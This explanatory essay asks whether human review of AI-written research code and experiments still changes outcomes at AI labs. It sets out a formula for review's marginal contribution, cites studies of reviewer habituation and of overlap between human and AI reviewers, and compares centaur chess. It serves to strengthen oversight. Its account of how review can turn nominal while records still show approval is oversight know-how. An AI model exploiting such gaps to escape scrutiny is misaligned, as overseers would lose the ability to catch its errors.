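# Does human review of AI-written research work still change outcomes? How to measure it

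## Where people still review AI-written research work

In human review of AI-written research work, a person reads the code, analysis or plans that an AI system has produced and can change them, reject them or redirect the work. At the leading AI companies, AI systems now write most of the code and do a growing share of the research behind the next generation of models. These companies depend on human review as one of their main safeguards against errors and against models doing things their developers never asked for.

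To tell whether its reviews help, a lab needs to know their marginal contribution, which is how much worse the outcomes would be if the same process ran without them. Evidence on this includes results from chess tournaments in which people teamed up with programs, studies of ordinary code review, and experiments in which researchers plant an error and see who finds it. The worry is that the contribution could shrink to almost nothing while the reviews continue as before and the lab still counts them as a safeguard.

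### One experiment, from goal to report

In an invented but ordinary example, a researcher wants to know whether removing duplicate documents from the training data makes a small language model better at arithmetic. She gives this goal to an agent, an AI system that runs code and uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little help. The agent starts by planning to remove the duplicates from a copy of the data, train one model on the original and another on the cleaned copy, with one pass through each, and then compare the two models on a set of arithmetic problems.

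The researcher can read this plan before the AI carries it out, and a careful reader would notice that the cleaned copy is smaller. One pass through it is therefore less training, so the comparison mixes up the effect of the duplicates with the effect of stopping early. At this stage she can fix the experiment with a single sentence ("train both for the same number of steps"). A human decision that changes what the AI works on or how it does the work is called a redirection.

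Suppose she misses it. The agent writes the code and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the team's shared code. If the team accepts the change, it merges the pull request, and everyone's work then runs on the new version. Several checks usually come before the merge. Automated tests run the new code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. An AI reviewer, which is another model, reads the change and comments on bugs or security holes. A human reviewer, typically a colleague, may then approve the change or ask for a different one.

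All of them could easily miss the flaw in the arithmetic experiment, because the code does exactly what the plan called for. A test can confirm that the filter removes duplicates, but not that the comparison is fair.

Next the agent launches the two training runs, watches them and restarts whatever crashes, while the researcher can look in and stop them. Finally it writes a report, concluding that cleaning the data made the model slightly worse and recommending that the duplicates be kept. This is the researcher's last chance to ask how long each model trained. Fixing the mistake now requires two more training runs, while earlier it would have taken a sentence. If she doesn't ask, the mistake becomes an escaped defect, which is a significant error that passes review and is discovered later or never.

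Real research is messier than this, but people review it at much the same points. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six phases proposed by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents did more in every phase in August than in January, though high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what they produced. People still decided what to prioritize, which results to pursue, and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

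They also intervened often during the work. Over roughly the six months before that September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports later OpenAI estimates that agents completed 35% of tasks of this length without human intervention in October, up from 13% in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the share rose from 23% to 46%.

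In some projects, people already don't review the steps between the setup and the final report. In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own AI use published in June 2026, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. By that rubric, the agents did far better than two human researchers had done in about a week. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and someone reading the final report has to think to ask about that kind of limit.

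### How much there is to read

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Output per person was flat from 2021 through 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic's leaders have also publicly put Claude's share of code at 90% or more. That figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines merged into production that the company can trace to Claude. The 80% figure is probably low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining code was auto-generated rather than typed by a person. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, since it counts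 lines without regard to their quality.

The amount of code still matters for review, though, because someone has to read it. Suppose that in 2024 an engineer merged 50 lines a day and a colleague spent half an hour reading them. At the same pace, eight times as much code would take four hours. (The eightfold increase is Anthropic's figure; the other numbers are made up.) If the colleague produces just as much and somebody has to read that too, everyone spends half the working day on review. If some of the extra code is padding, review takes a little less time, because repetitive code is quicker to skim. But the team still has to spend far more time reading, read much faster, or leave some of the work to other checks.

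Anthropic warns that review will hold back AI development if people can't keep up with what Claude writes, and also says that "human code review has become a new bottleneck." The company now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective analysis, it found that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat site. The engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs, so this is decent evidence that the AI reviewer adds something. The analysis did not test whether a human reviewer would find the other two thirds.

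OpenAI met the same limit on a smaller scale. Three of its engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, roughly 100 per engineer per month, according to a secondhand account in The Bitcoin Street Journal's *OpenAI details Codex's improved coding efficiency with new testing harness* (2026). When the agents produced more code than people could check, the team relied on automated tests and linters (programs that flag code that breaks set rules).

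Company-wide figures for OpenAI are less certain. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said in spring 2026 that AI was writing roughly 80% of its code, but added that it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's coding agent, Codex, accounts for 99.8% of weekly output tokens (the word fragments that models produce) within OpenAI. That figure is a share of the output of its AI tools, not a share of its code, and it leaves out everything people type.

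Google's series is the longest. AI generated 25% of its new code in 2024, 50% by the fall of 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google may not release another figure. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reported that by October its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, considered the percentage no longer relevant, and that Google was tracking productivity and quality instead. The three companies shouldn't be ranked on these figures, because Anthropic counts merged lines, Google refers to "new code" and Brockman was giving a rough estimate on a stage.

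### What "a human reviewed it" can mean

Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code and that human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes the code as subject to engineers' approval. Such a statement can mean any of three things, and a lab could honestly make it even if only the weakest were true.

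The weakest claim about a review is that it took place, meaning that someone with the authority to reject the work opened the pull request page and approved it, possibly without reading the changes.

A stronger claim is that the reviewer understood what the change does, why the agent made it that way and what could go wrong. This gets harder as the volume grows. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic, or more than 35 per working day. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in their heads. Anthropic does not say how closely anyone read the fixes. They reduced errors of that class by a factor of a thousand, but a lab can measure such a drop without anyone understanding each change. One Anthropic employee said of the bad days, when everything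 breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

The strongest claim is that the review changed the outcome, as when the reviewer of the arithmetic experiment asked for equal training and the team reached a different conclusion about its data. A reviewer can understand a change perfectly and find only the bug that the AI reviewer had already flagged, so the code would have turned out the same without her. She can also change the outcome without understanding the work, for example if she is puzzled and asks for a second run, which exposes an error she never suspected.

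Nominal oversight is review that still takes place and leaves a record but no longer changes outcomes. The definition is based on outcomes because a safeguard is meant to affect them, and a reviewer can rename a variable in every pull request without affecting anything that matters. It has to apply to a body of work over time, because most changes may be fine and one approval without comments is therefore no sign of trouble.

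A related idea is the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that a research process needs and the oversight it gets. The size of the gap doesn't show whether human review changes outcomes. If agents only fix spelling in internal documents, the approvals may be purely nominal and the gap still close to zero, because the work hardly needed review. If reviewers have time for only a tenth of the work but catch most of the defects in that tenth, they are making a real contribution, even though the gap may be enormous.

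There is some reason to expect the gap to widen. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI reported, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The hours people have for reading do not grow with agent hours, though the need for oversight may grow more slowly than agent hours because better agents make fewer mistakes per hour.

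### Why a lab could miss the change

Code hosting software records who approved a pull request and when, but not whether that person read it. A reviewer who studies the change for an hour leaves the same entry as one who glances at the title, so the share of pull requests with a recorded approval can stay at 100% even as reviewers gradually stop reading the changes.

Review records look very different where approval is optional. Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents on the public code-hosting service GitHub, found that 96.5% of the merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex had no review record in eight weeks from late August to late October 2026. The median time to merge was eight minutes. In a smaller sample, a person other than the author had reviewed 19.2% of merged changes, and 28.6% in repositories that belonged to companies or had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks). Many of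 these will be hobby projects where the owner asked for the change and looked it over before merging, so the figures are weak evidence about AI labs. They do suggest that people often skip formal review when they can. A lab that requires approval will have no missing review records, so it loses the easiest sign that people have stopped reading the changes.

A lab might instead measure how often its staff correct the AI. At Anthropic, the rate at which people correct, redirect or take over from Claude mid-task has fallen steadily for a year. The company treats this as evidence that Claude's code works, and better code surely explains some of the fall. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. But a session counts as a success when a Claude judge finds that the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections, so the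 success rate could also rise because people have stopped checking, though the judge may spot some of the failures they miss. The falling correction rate alone is consistent with both better work and less scrutiny. OpenAI's September figures are somewhat more reliable on this point because the company included only tasks for which it could find a true outcome to compare against.

Two public statements from Google also don't show how often the people involved in AI research work changed the result. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and some automated components in which "humans remain involved." The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, called recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build their successors) a major factor in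 the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both may be right if AI helps a lot with some parts of the work but only a little overall.

Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's account, said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that organizations still need to work out the tools to verify AI systems' work. Errors in production software can show up when users complain or servers go down, but a flawed experiment may give no such signal. In the experiment about duplicates, the tests would pass, a reviewer would approve the work, and the lab would probably discover that its belief about training data was wrong only if someone happened to rerun the comparison with equal training.

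## What "marginal contribution" means, with a worked calculation

To measure the marginal contribution of human review directly, a lab would have to compare the same work with and without the human reviewer, keeping the agent, tasks, automated tests and AI reviewer the same. But no lab observes both versions of the same change. When a reviewer finds a bug on Tuesday, the lab doesn't learn whether a test would have exposed it on Wednesday. The contribution depends on this counterfactual, so the lab has to estimate it and can't look it up in the review records.

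### Eight defects in a thousand changes

For plain errors, the estimate takes three numbers. The defect rate, d, is the share of changes that contain a defect when they reach the reviewer. The detection rate, s, is the share of those defects that the reviewer finds. The overlap, o, is the share of the reviewer's catches that another check would have made anyway. The marginal contribution per change is then

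M = d × s × (1 − o)

In an invented example, agents submit 1,000 changes, and 80 of them contain one defect each, so the defect rate d is 0.08. Human reviewers find 30% of the defects, which is 24. The tests and the AI reviewer would have caught two thirds of those 24 without human help. That leaves 8 defects that only people caught, so the marginal contribution M is 0.08 × 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.008 defects per change. A lab that counted all 24 catches would overstate its reviewers' marginal contribution by a factor of three.

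The values of d and o depend on when the lab counts defects. If the AI reviewer runs first and the agent fixes whatever it flags before a person looks, those defects no longer belong in d, and o should cover only the later checks. If the person and the AI reviewer read the same version, the AI's finds belong in o. A lab that subtracts those finds twice, once from d and once through o, will underestimate what its human reviewers contribute.

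The detection rate of the other checks is a valid estimate of o only if what they find is statistically independent of what people find. In that case, if tests and AI review find 60% of all defects, they would also be expected to find 60% of the ones that people found. But some defects are easy for everyone to find, which raises the overlap, and people may look for things that the other checks ignore, which lowers it.

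### What a catch is worth and what review costs

Eight catches could be misspelled log messages or ruined training runs. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology advise leaving minor and cosmetic defects out of most such counts, because a team can improve its numbers by nitpicking more or less. A lab can also calculate M separately for each level of severity, then multiply each result by the damage a defect of that severity would do if it went uncaught.

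From this the lab has to subtract the time lost to delays and to good work that reviewers wrongly reject. Say each of the 8 defects would have wasted 40 hours of work, so catching them saves 320 hours. If waiting for approval wastes six minutes per change, 100 hours are lost to delays. If reviewers also reject ten good changes, and each takes five hours to defend or redo, another 50 hours are lost. The net gain is 170 hours, which becomes a loss of 80 hours once the lab counts 15 minutes of reading per change.

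Waits for review can be long. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects. The median time from a pull request's opening to its review was 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews and 13.5 hours in the later half. Most of the increase was probably time in a queue. An agent can work on something else while it waits, so the project probably loses less time than the full wait.

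A reviewer can also make good work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI models wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and a model then reviewed each draft and submitted a final version without running the code. When OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, reviewed drafts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, it repaired 3 wrong solutions and broke 13 correct ones. Counting only the repairs would make the review look helpful, although it resulted in 10 fewer correct solutions. Human reviewers can also break correct code by insisting on an unnecessary change.

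### Six catches, two explanations

A year later, the reviewers in the invented example catch only 6 defects per 1,000 changes. Perhaps the AI has improved, so that only 20 changes are defective and reviewers still find 30% of the defects. Or perhaps the AI is no better, but the reviewers have stopped reading carefully and now find 7.5%.

| Per 1,000 changes | At the start | Better AI | Weaker reviewers |
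|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Detection rate | 30% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Reviewers catch | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| Reviewers miss | 56 | 14 | 74 |
| Only people catch (o = 2/3) | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The count of catches doesn't show which of these happened. Neither does the marginal contribution, which falls from 8 to 2 in both cases if the overlap is the same. But 14 defects get past the reviewers with better AI, compared with 74 with weaker reviewers. Tests will stop some of these, but the lab can't work out how many from o, which describes only the defects that reviewers found. A low M is therefore harmless if the work has few defects left to find, but alarming if it still has many.

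Review records show only the product of d and s. To separate them, a lab needs to measure at least one without relying on the reviewers' ordinary catches, for example by testing reviewers with planted errors.

The open-source data have this ambiguity. As the reviewers Yu and colleagues followed gained experience with agents' pull requests, the share of their reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% per review. Yu and colleagues lean towards thinking that reviewers had become habituated and were inspecting less, but they had no direct measure of the agents' code quality and acknowledge that it may have improved. Better code would also leave less to comment on, which weakens the drop in comments as evidence of habituation.

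Both explanations can also be true at once, because people get worse at finding things that are rare. In visual search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and US airport screeners show the same effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as hard to reduce. Reading code is unlike scanning an image, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, the table's "Better AI" column probably sets detection too high by keeping it at 30%. If detection fell to 20% as defects became rarer, reviewers would catch 4 of the 20 defects.

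### Compared with what?

At the start of the example, the reviewers add 24 catches compared with no checking at all, and 8 compared with tests and AI review alone. A lab deciding whether to keep human review needs the second figure, because it would keep the other checks.

Average and marginal value differ for the same reason. Over 250 hours of reading, the reviewers average about one catch every 10 hours, but if they stopped, the lab would lose only one catch for every 31 hours saved. The other checks also make the remaining 16 catches, so the lab could drop either the reviewers or the other checks without losing any of those. That doesn't justify dropping both, because the lab would then lose all 16.

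An experiment with AI reviewers illustrates how much a reviewer's individual score can differ from what that reviewer adds. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one model. Two separate reviews by that model together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another developer's top model together found 56.7%, although the two models' individual scores were not significantly different. Two reviews by the other developer's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come partly from using a stronger reviewer rather than only from using a different one.

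A reviewer's marginal contribution also depends on which model wrote the draft. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Codex's review raised the pass rate of its own drafts by 12.9 percentage points but lowered that of Claude's drafts by 8.6. Claude's review raised the pass rate of Codex's drafts by 18.1 points and did not change that of its own. A lab therefore can't measure a reviewer's contribution once and assume it will be the same for the next model's drafts.

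The baseline also changes. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its AI reviewer. If people find the same defects as before, the AI now also finds more of them, so people's marginal contribution falls. People may also change how they read. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a team where several AI agents check each pull request. The human reviewer skims most of them for design problems and assumes the agents have checked whether the code works, so if the agents haven't, nobody has checked.

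AI review alone may be a weaker baseline than its detection rate suggests, because the models that review tend to make the same mistakes as the models that write. Two models may therefore agree because both are wrong in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Choosing a reviewer from another model family helps somewhat. It lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026).

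### How large the overlap is

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurement for code. It turned comments that human reviewers had made on real pull requests into tests, each of which fails until someone fixes the problem. AI tools then reviewed the same pull requests, and a coding agent revised the code according to their comments. Individual tools led to fixes for 20.1% to 32.1% of the 234 problems, and the four tools together for 41.5%. If o were 41.5%, more than half of the problems that human reviewers catch would go unfixed without them.

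This value is rough. The researchers kept only the 234 of 1,313 comments that they could turn into reliable tests, so these are not a random sample. About four fifths of the tests inspect the text of the code without running it, so many of the comments may have been more about how the code was written than whether it worked. The scoring is also strict. One tool flagged the same length limit on a database field as the human had, but got no credit because it suggested raising the limit instead of removing it.

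*Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) reports a similar overlap for a different task, checking whether software is easy to use. Human inspectors found 72 defects, and two AI systems together found 33 of them, or 46%. The AI systems also found 55 defects that the inspectors missed.

AI and human reviewers raise very few of the same concerns about the files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, gave three AI reviewers the full project and compared their comments with 1,912 concerns that people had raised. Each AI found between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns, and all three together found 6.9%. People had objected that a rule was missing, false or unnecessary, and tests can't settle most of those objections. A third of one AI's reviews were brief dismissals, so a better setup would probably find more of the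 concerns.

Low overlap doesn't guarantee a large contribution. In the same study, Yang and colleagues found that nobody substantively reviewed 71.9% of changes to these files. Only people caught almost all of the problems they found there, but they could catch little because they seldom looked. In the formula, 1 − o was close to 1, but s was small.

AI research falls somewhere between these cases. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which compared human and AI reviews of research papers, found that the AI systems listed concrete technical problems exhaustively while people concentrated on higher-level judgments. An AI reviewer might well flag the unequal training in the experiment about duplicate documents, if given the plan. People would be more likely to question whether duplicates were worth studying.

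*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents supersede human inspection, partly because an agent can consider the whole file, its tests and its history at once, while a person reads only the changed lines. If that is right, o for code will approach 1 and M will approach 0 however carefully people read. The measured overlaps don't support this yet, but they come from models that newer ones have replaced. A lab would have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed its AI reviewer.

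### What the formula leaves out

Review can prevent errors as well as catch them, because people may take more care when they expect someone to check. The strongest evidence for this comes from far outside software. *Monitoring Corruption* describes a randomized experiment with more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Engineers estimated what each road should have cost and compared that with what the village reported. Some villages learned in advance that their chance of a government audit had risen from the usual 4% to 100%. Missing spending fell from 27.7 to 19.2 percentage points, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*.

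The size of that effect is a poor guide to code, because programmers have no road money to steal. But software engineers do describe feeling accountable to the colleagues who read their work. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) compares this to a social contract and finds that it becomes a matter of personal standards when the reviewer is an AI. When an agent writes the code, the prospect of review might make the person who instructs it and submits the result more careful. Even a small effect would matter. If the defect rate is 8% with the prospect of review and would be 9% without it, review prevents 10 defects per 1,000 changes, which is more than the 8 that only people catch.

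Review could also make authors careless, because they rely on the reviewer to catch mistakes. To prevent this, the team that O'Reilly describes made each author responsible for a change from start to finish, including any bugs that appear after release.

Reviewers also learn the code. In 278,790 review conversations, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that more than 95% of AI agents' comments were about improving code or finding defects, while human reviewers also asked how things worked and shared knowledge. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that researchers who are less hands-on could lose the detailed understanding needed to spot errors. Even if a month of review catches nothing, it may therefore keep the detection rate from falling the following year. This benefit may be smaller with AI authors, because reviewers can learn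 a colleague's weak spots, whereas a language model's competence is uneven and partly random, according to *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026).

Redirection that prevents a defect lowers the calculated contribution of human review. If the researcher reads the plan for the duplicates experiment and asks for equal training, she prevents the flawed comparison, so there is one defect fewer and d goes down. Redirection can also help without correcting any error, for example when a researcher stops a sound experiment on an unimportant question and saves the lab weeks of computing.

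The formula can include rare, severe catches, but a lab can easily miss them in a sample. Suppose that one change in 10,000 contains a defect that only a person would catch and that would otherwise lose the lab 20,000 hours, perhaps by corrupting the results behind a decision to release a model. Catching these defects saves an average of 2,000 hours per 1,000 changes, compared with 320 hours for the 8 ordinary catches. But about nine in ten samples of 1,000 changes would contain no such defect, and a lab that studied one of those samples would conclude that review was barely worth the time it took.

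AI reviewers also make such catches. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login checks of a production service. The AI reviewer flagged it, and the engineer said they would not have caught it themselves. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that AI reviewers tend to criticize correct code too much, so AI review alone could lose some good work that a person might have saved by overruling the AI. A count of defects also misses this human contribution.

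### How a lab could estimate each part

A holdout, in which randomly chosen changes skip human review, can estimate the whole effect on defects, but it doesn't show whether a decline comes from d, s or o. Chan and colleagues propose a less drastic method, in which a company takes a random sample of AI-generated code, analyses and training logs and records what kind of human review each item received, what defects it had, how severe they were and when they were found. They rate this as the most laborious of their measures of oversight, partly because researchers can disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper. The record also can't replace a randomized comparison, because people tend to review risky work more closely, so closely reviewed work may have more defects.

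| Quantity | Kind of study that can estimate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Defect rate (d) | Experts audit a random sample of changes before review, or use capture-recapture, which estimates the total from how many defects two independent reviewers both find | Experts miss defects too, and may all miss the same ones |
| Detection rate (s) | Tests with planted errors | Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones |
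| Overlap (o) | The lab runs its other checks on the uncorrected versions of changes in which people found defects | The result goes out of date when the AI reviewer changes |
| Severity | The lab follows escaped defects through incident records and reruns, and experts estimate what the caught ones would have cost | The worst defects are too rare to appear in most samples |
| Redirection | Replayed decisions, in which people and models choose the next step from the same point in a past project | Nobody knows for certain where the path not taken would have led |

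## What the chess record shows about people adding value to machines

A lab never sees the same change both with and without human review, but chess tournaments come close to that comparison. Both engines (programs that play chess) and centaurs (teams of one or more people and chess programs) can enter. They play under the same rules and for the same points, so their results can show whether the people make a difference. Players have held such contests on and off since 2005, while engines went from slightly better than the best humans to far better.

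### From León to the amateur champions

Garry Kasparov was world champion when he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he tried out an idea he called Advanced Chess in a match against Veselin Topalov, with each player using a PC running a chess program. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. In a 2010 essay in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov explained that the programs protected both players from tactical mistakes, so his advantage in calculating tactics no longer counted.

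Six games is a small sample, and because no engine played alone, the León match couldn't show whether a person improves on a machine. At most, it suggests that the programs could already do the part of chess at which Kasparov was better than Topalov.

Entrants in the eight PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments, held online between May 2005 and April 2008, could use any programs, computers and human helpers they liked. Engines also played alone. The prizes totaled $132,000, according to a chronology by Ozymandias (2019), a pseudonymous centaur player.

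In the first of these events, Kasparov wrote, teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest engines. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament, ahead of grandmasters and entrants with more computing power. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

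Kasparov's explanation became the best-known claim about centaurs, but he based it on a single tournament and offered it after the fact. Some team would have won whether or not its process mattered. The amateurs were apparently very good at making their programs look deeply into a position, but nobody gave other teams the same process to see if they improved too.

The eight tournaments together are better evidence. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, wrote that the results favored centaurs, despite some spectacular successes by engines. The advantage was larger in round-robin events, where everyone plays everyone, than in open events, where pairings were made at short notice. Nickel attributed this difference to preparation, meaning that some of what people added came from studying the opponent before the game.

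The economist Tyler Cowen then used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*. He argued that a person with a computer plays better than a computer alone, provided the person knows what they are doing. He also wrote that programs might soon be so good that the person would add no advantage.

### Grading the moves instead of the results

Cowen drew on data from Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master at chess. Regan graded moves with a chess engine, which makes it possible to compare players who never met. His 2010 study used the engine Rybka 3. Many freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, so their grades may have been inflated by moves that matched Rybka 3's own choices.

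To avoid this, Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, repeated the study with Stockfish 4, a newly released engine of which only an ancestor existed at the time of the freestyle events. He collected 4,374 data points, each covering at least 100 moves, from freestyle tournaments, engine competitions and correspondence championships. He graded them in three ways:

- **Move matching** is the percentage of moves that agree with Stockfish's choice.
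- **Raw error** is how much worse the moves are than Stockfish's choice, on average, in Stockfish's own judgment.
- **Scaled error** adjusts this for the state of the game, because players make larger raw errors when one side is already ahead. People do this slightly more than engines.

For 2005 to 2008, Regan compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines alone. Two equally good groups would each have taken about half of the top places. Ranked by move matching, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. Ranked by either measure of error, they took slightly less than half.

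The measures can disagree because move matching ignores the size of a mistake. Suppose a team agrees with Stockfish on 65 moves out of 100, and each of the other 35 costs it a tenth of a pawn. An engine agrees on only 55, but its other 45 moves cost half as much each. The team wins easily on matching, yet it has given away 3.5 pawns and the engine only 2.25. (These numbers are invented.)

Regan traced the disagreement to one group of engine matches, run by the testing project CEGT, that had much lower error than the other computer events. Engines in those matches typically had two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move. The extra time may therefore partly explain the engines' lower error, but the study can't isolate its effect.

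Regan also acknowledged that his computer rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players had, though he argued that even a coarse grader can detect differences in quality. He noted too that adding engines from the five years after the last PAL/CSS event made the comparison unfair to the freestyle teams, who had played with older software. The teams still led clearly on move matching.

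We can also learn little about a typical team from only the top 100 performances. Engines could enter freestyle events alone, so some of the 850 performances may have involved no human choices during the game, which would make the human contribution look smaller than it was.

Cowen's statement that centaurs had played a striking share of the most accurate games ever is therefore true by one measure and doubtful by the other two. Error is arguably the more relevant measure here, because a single large mistake can lose a game, while ten harmless deviations from Stockfish's top moves cannot. Even in their best years, centaurs clearly led in tournament results but not in avoiding errors.

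### When the advantage disappeared

In November 2013, only months after his book came out, Cowen was already wondering whether the turning point had arrived. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on his blog, listed what a person could still do for an engine:

- steer its search towards promising moves
- notice where two programs disagree and make them look again
- manage the clock
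- set traps for an opponent whose prepared openings are known

Cowen expected most of these to become harder as the programs improved. Some players in an online discussion he followed thought that people no longer helped in games of 90 minutes a side but still helped when they had a day per move.

The Freestyle Battle 2014 provided a test three months later. Each of the 30 players played all the others, with 90 minutes a side plus 15 seconds per move. Before every round, players chose whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play by itself. Nickel, the tournament director, counted the games between centaurs and engines after 18 of the 29 rounds.

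| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaurs' share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

Some of the centaurs' modest lead came from playing White, which has the advantage of moving first, in 54 of the 96 games. If they had played both colors equally often, their share would have been about 54%. Two equally strong sides would end up at least that far from an even score about one time in eight by chance.

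Some of the centaurs' success against the other engines may have come from better hardware rather than better decisions. Cryptic, a private engine that ran on unusually powerful computers, held them to an even score. But even the engines playing alone used opening moves that a person had prepared, so the comparison leaves out anything people contributed before the game.

Nickel found that the centaurs' advantage came mainly from the opening and almost vanished if they gained nothing there. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how one leading centaur player sought an advantage in the opening. Alcala knew that one opponent always let an engine play automatically, and he had seen another player beat its French Defence, a common reply to White's first move. So he prepared a line against that defence in which he expected engines to make mistakes.

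People also lost points for their teams. In round 9, Erdogan Günes could have won by continuing his attack, but his engines rated the attacking move as a draw, so he traded pieces into an equal ending. Nickel concluded that Günes trusted the engines too much. This is a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Günes's opponent, running a program called Komodo, saw the strength of the move while Günes was still thinking about it. Comparing programs, which Cowen thought people would stay good at, would have won Günes the game.

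Input errors decided other games. According to *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, one player entered the wrong rook move, which let the opponent keep a queen and win. The article excludes such games when it rates the players, just as testers exclude games in which an engine crashes. That makes sense for judging how well someone understands chess, but a test of whether adding a person helps should count these errors, because an engine playing alone doesn't make them.

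By 2017 the difference had become very hard to see. The same server held another tournament that year, with $20,000 in prizes. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Ozymandias rated the players by their performance after 20 rounds. Among those who had played nearly every round, two entries listed as engines ranked highest, followed by three centaurs. Only 13 rating points separated the five, so the first would be expected to score about 52% against the fifth. The leading engine had also been lucky to face two very weak opponents. In an earlier count, 89% of games had ended in draws.

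In *$20,000 ICUC*, a later discussion, Ozymandias still thought that a centaur plays better than an engine, but called the gap between the best of each "negligible" and the choice between them mostly a matter of style. Another participant, Thomas Zipproth, said that most wins had come from errors in prepared openings or from playing one of the few weak entrants. He warned that with so many draws, mouse slips and lost connections would start to decide the results.

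Human contributions should last longest in correspondence chess, because players may use engines freely and can think about a move for days. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship, which began in 2020, with only two more wins than losses. The winner of the fifth championship had twelve more wins than losses. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) reports that one of his wins resulted from a clerical error, and that strong events now regularly end without a single win.

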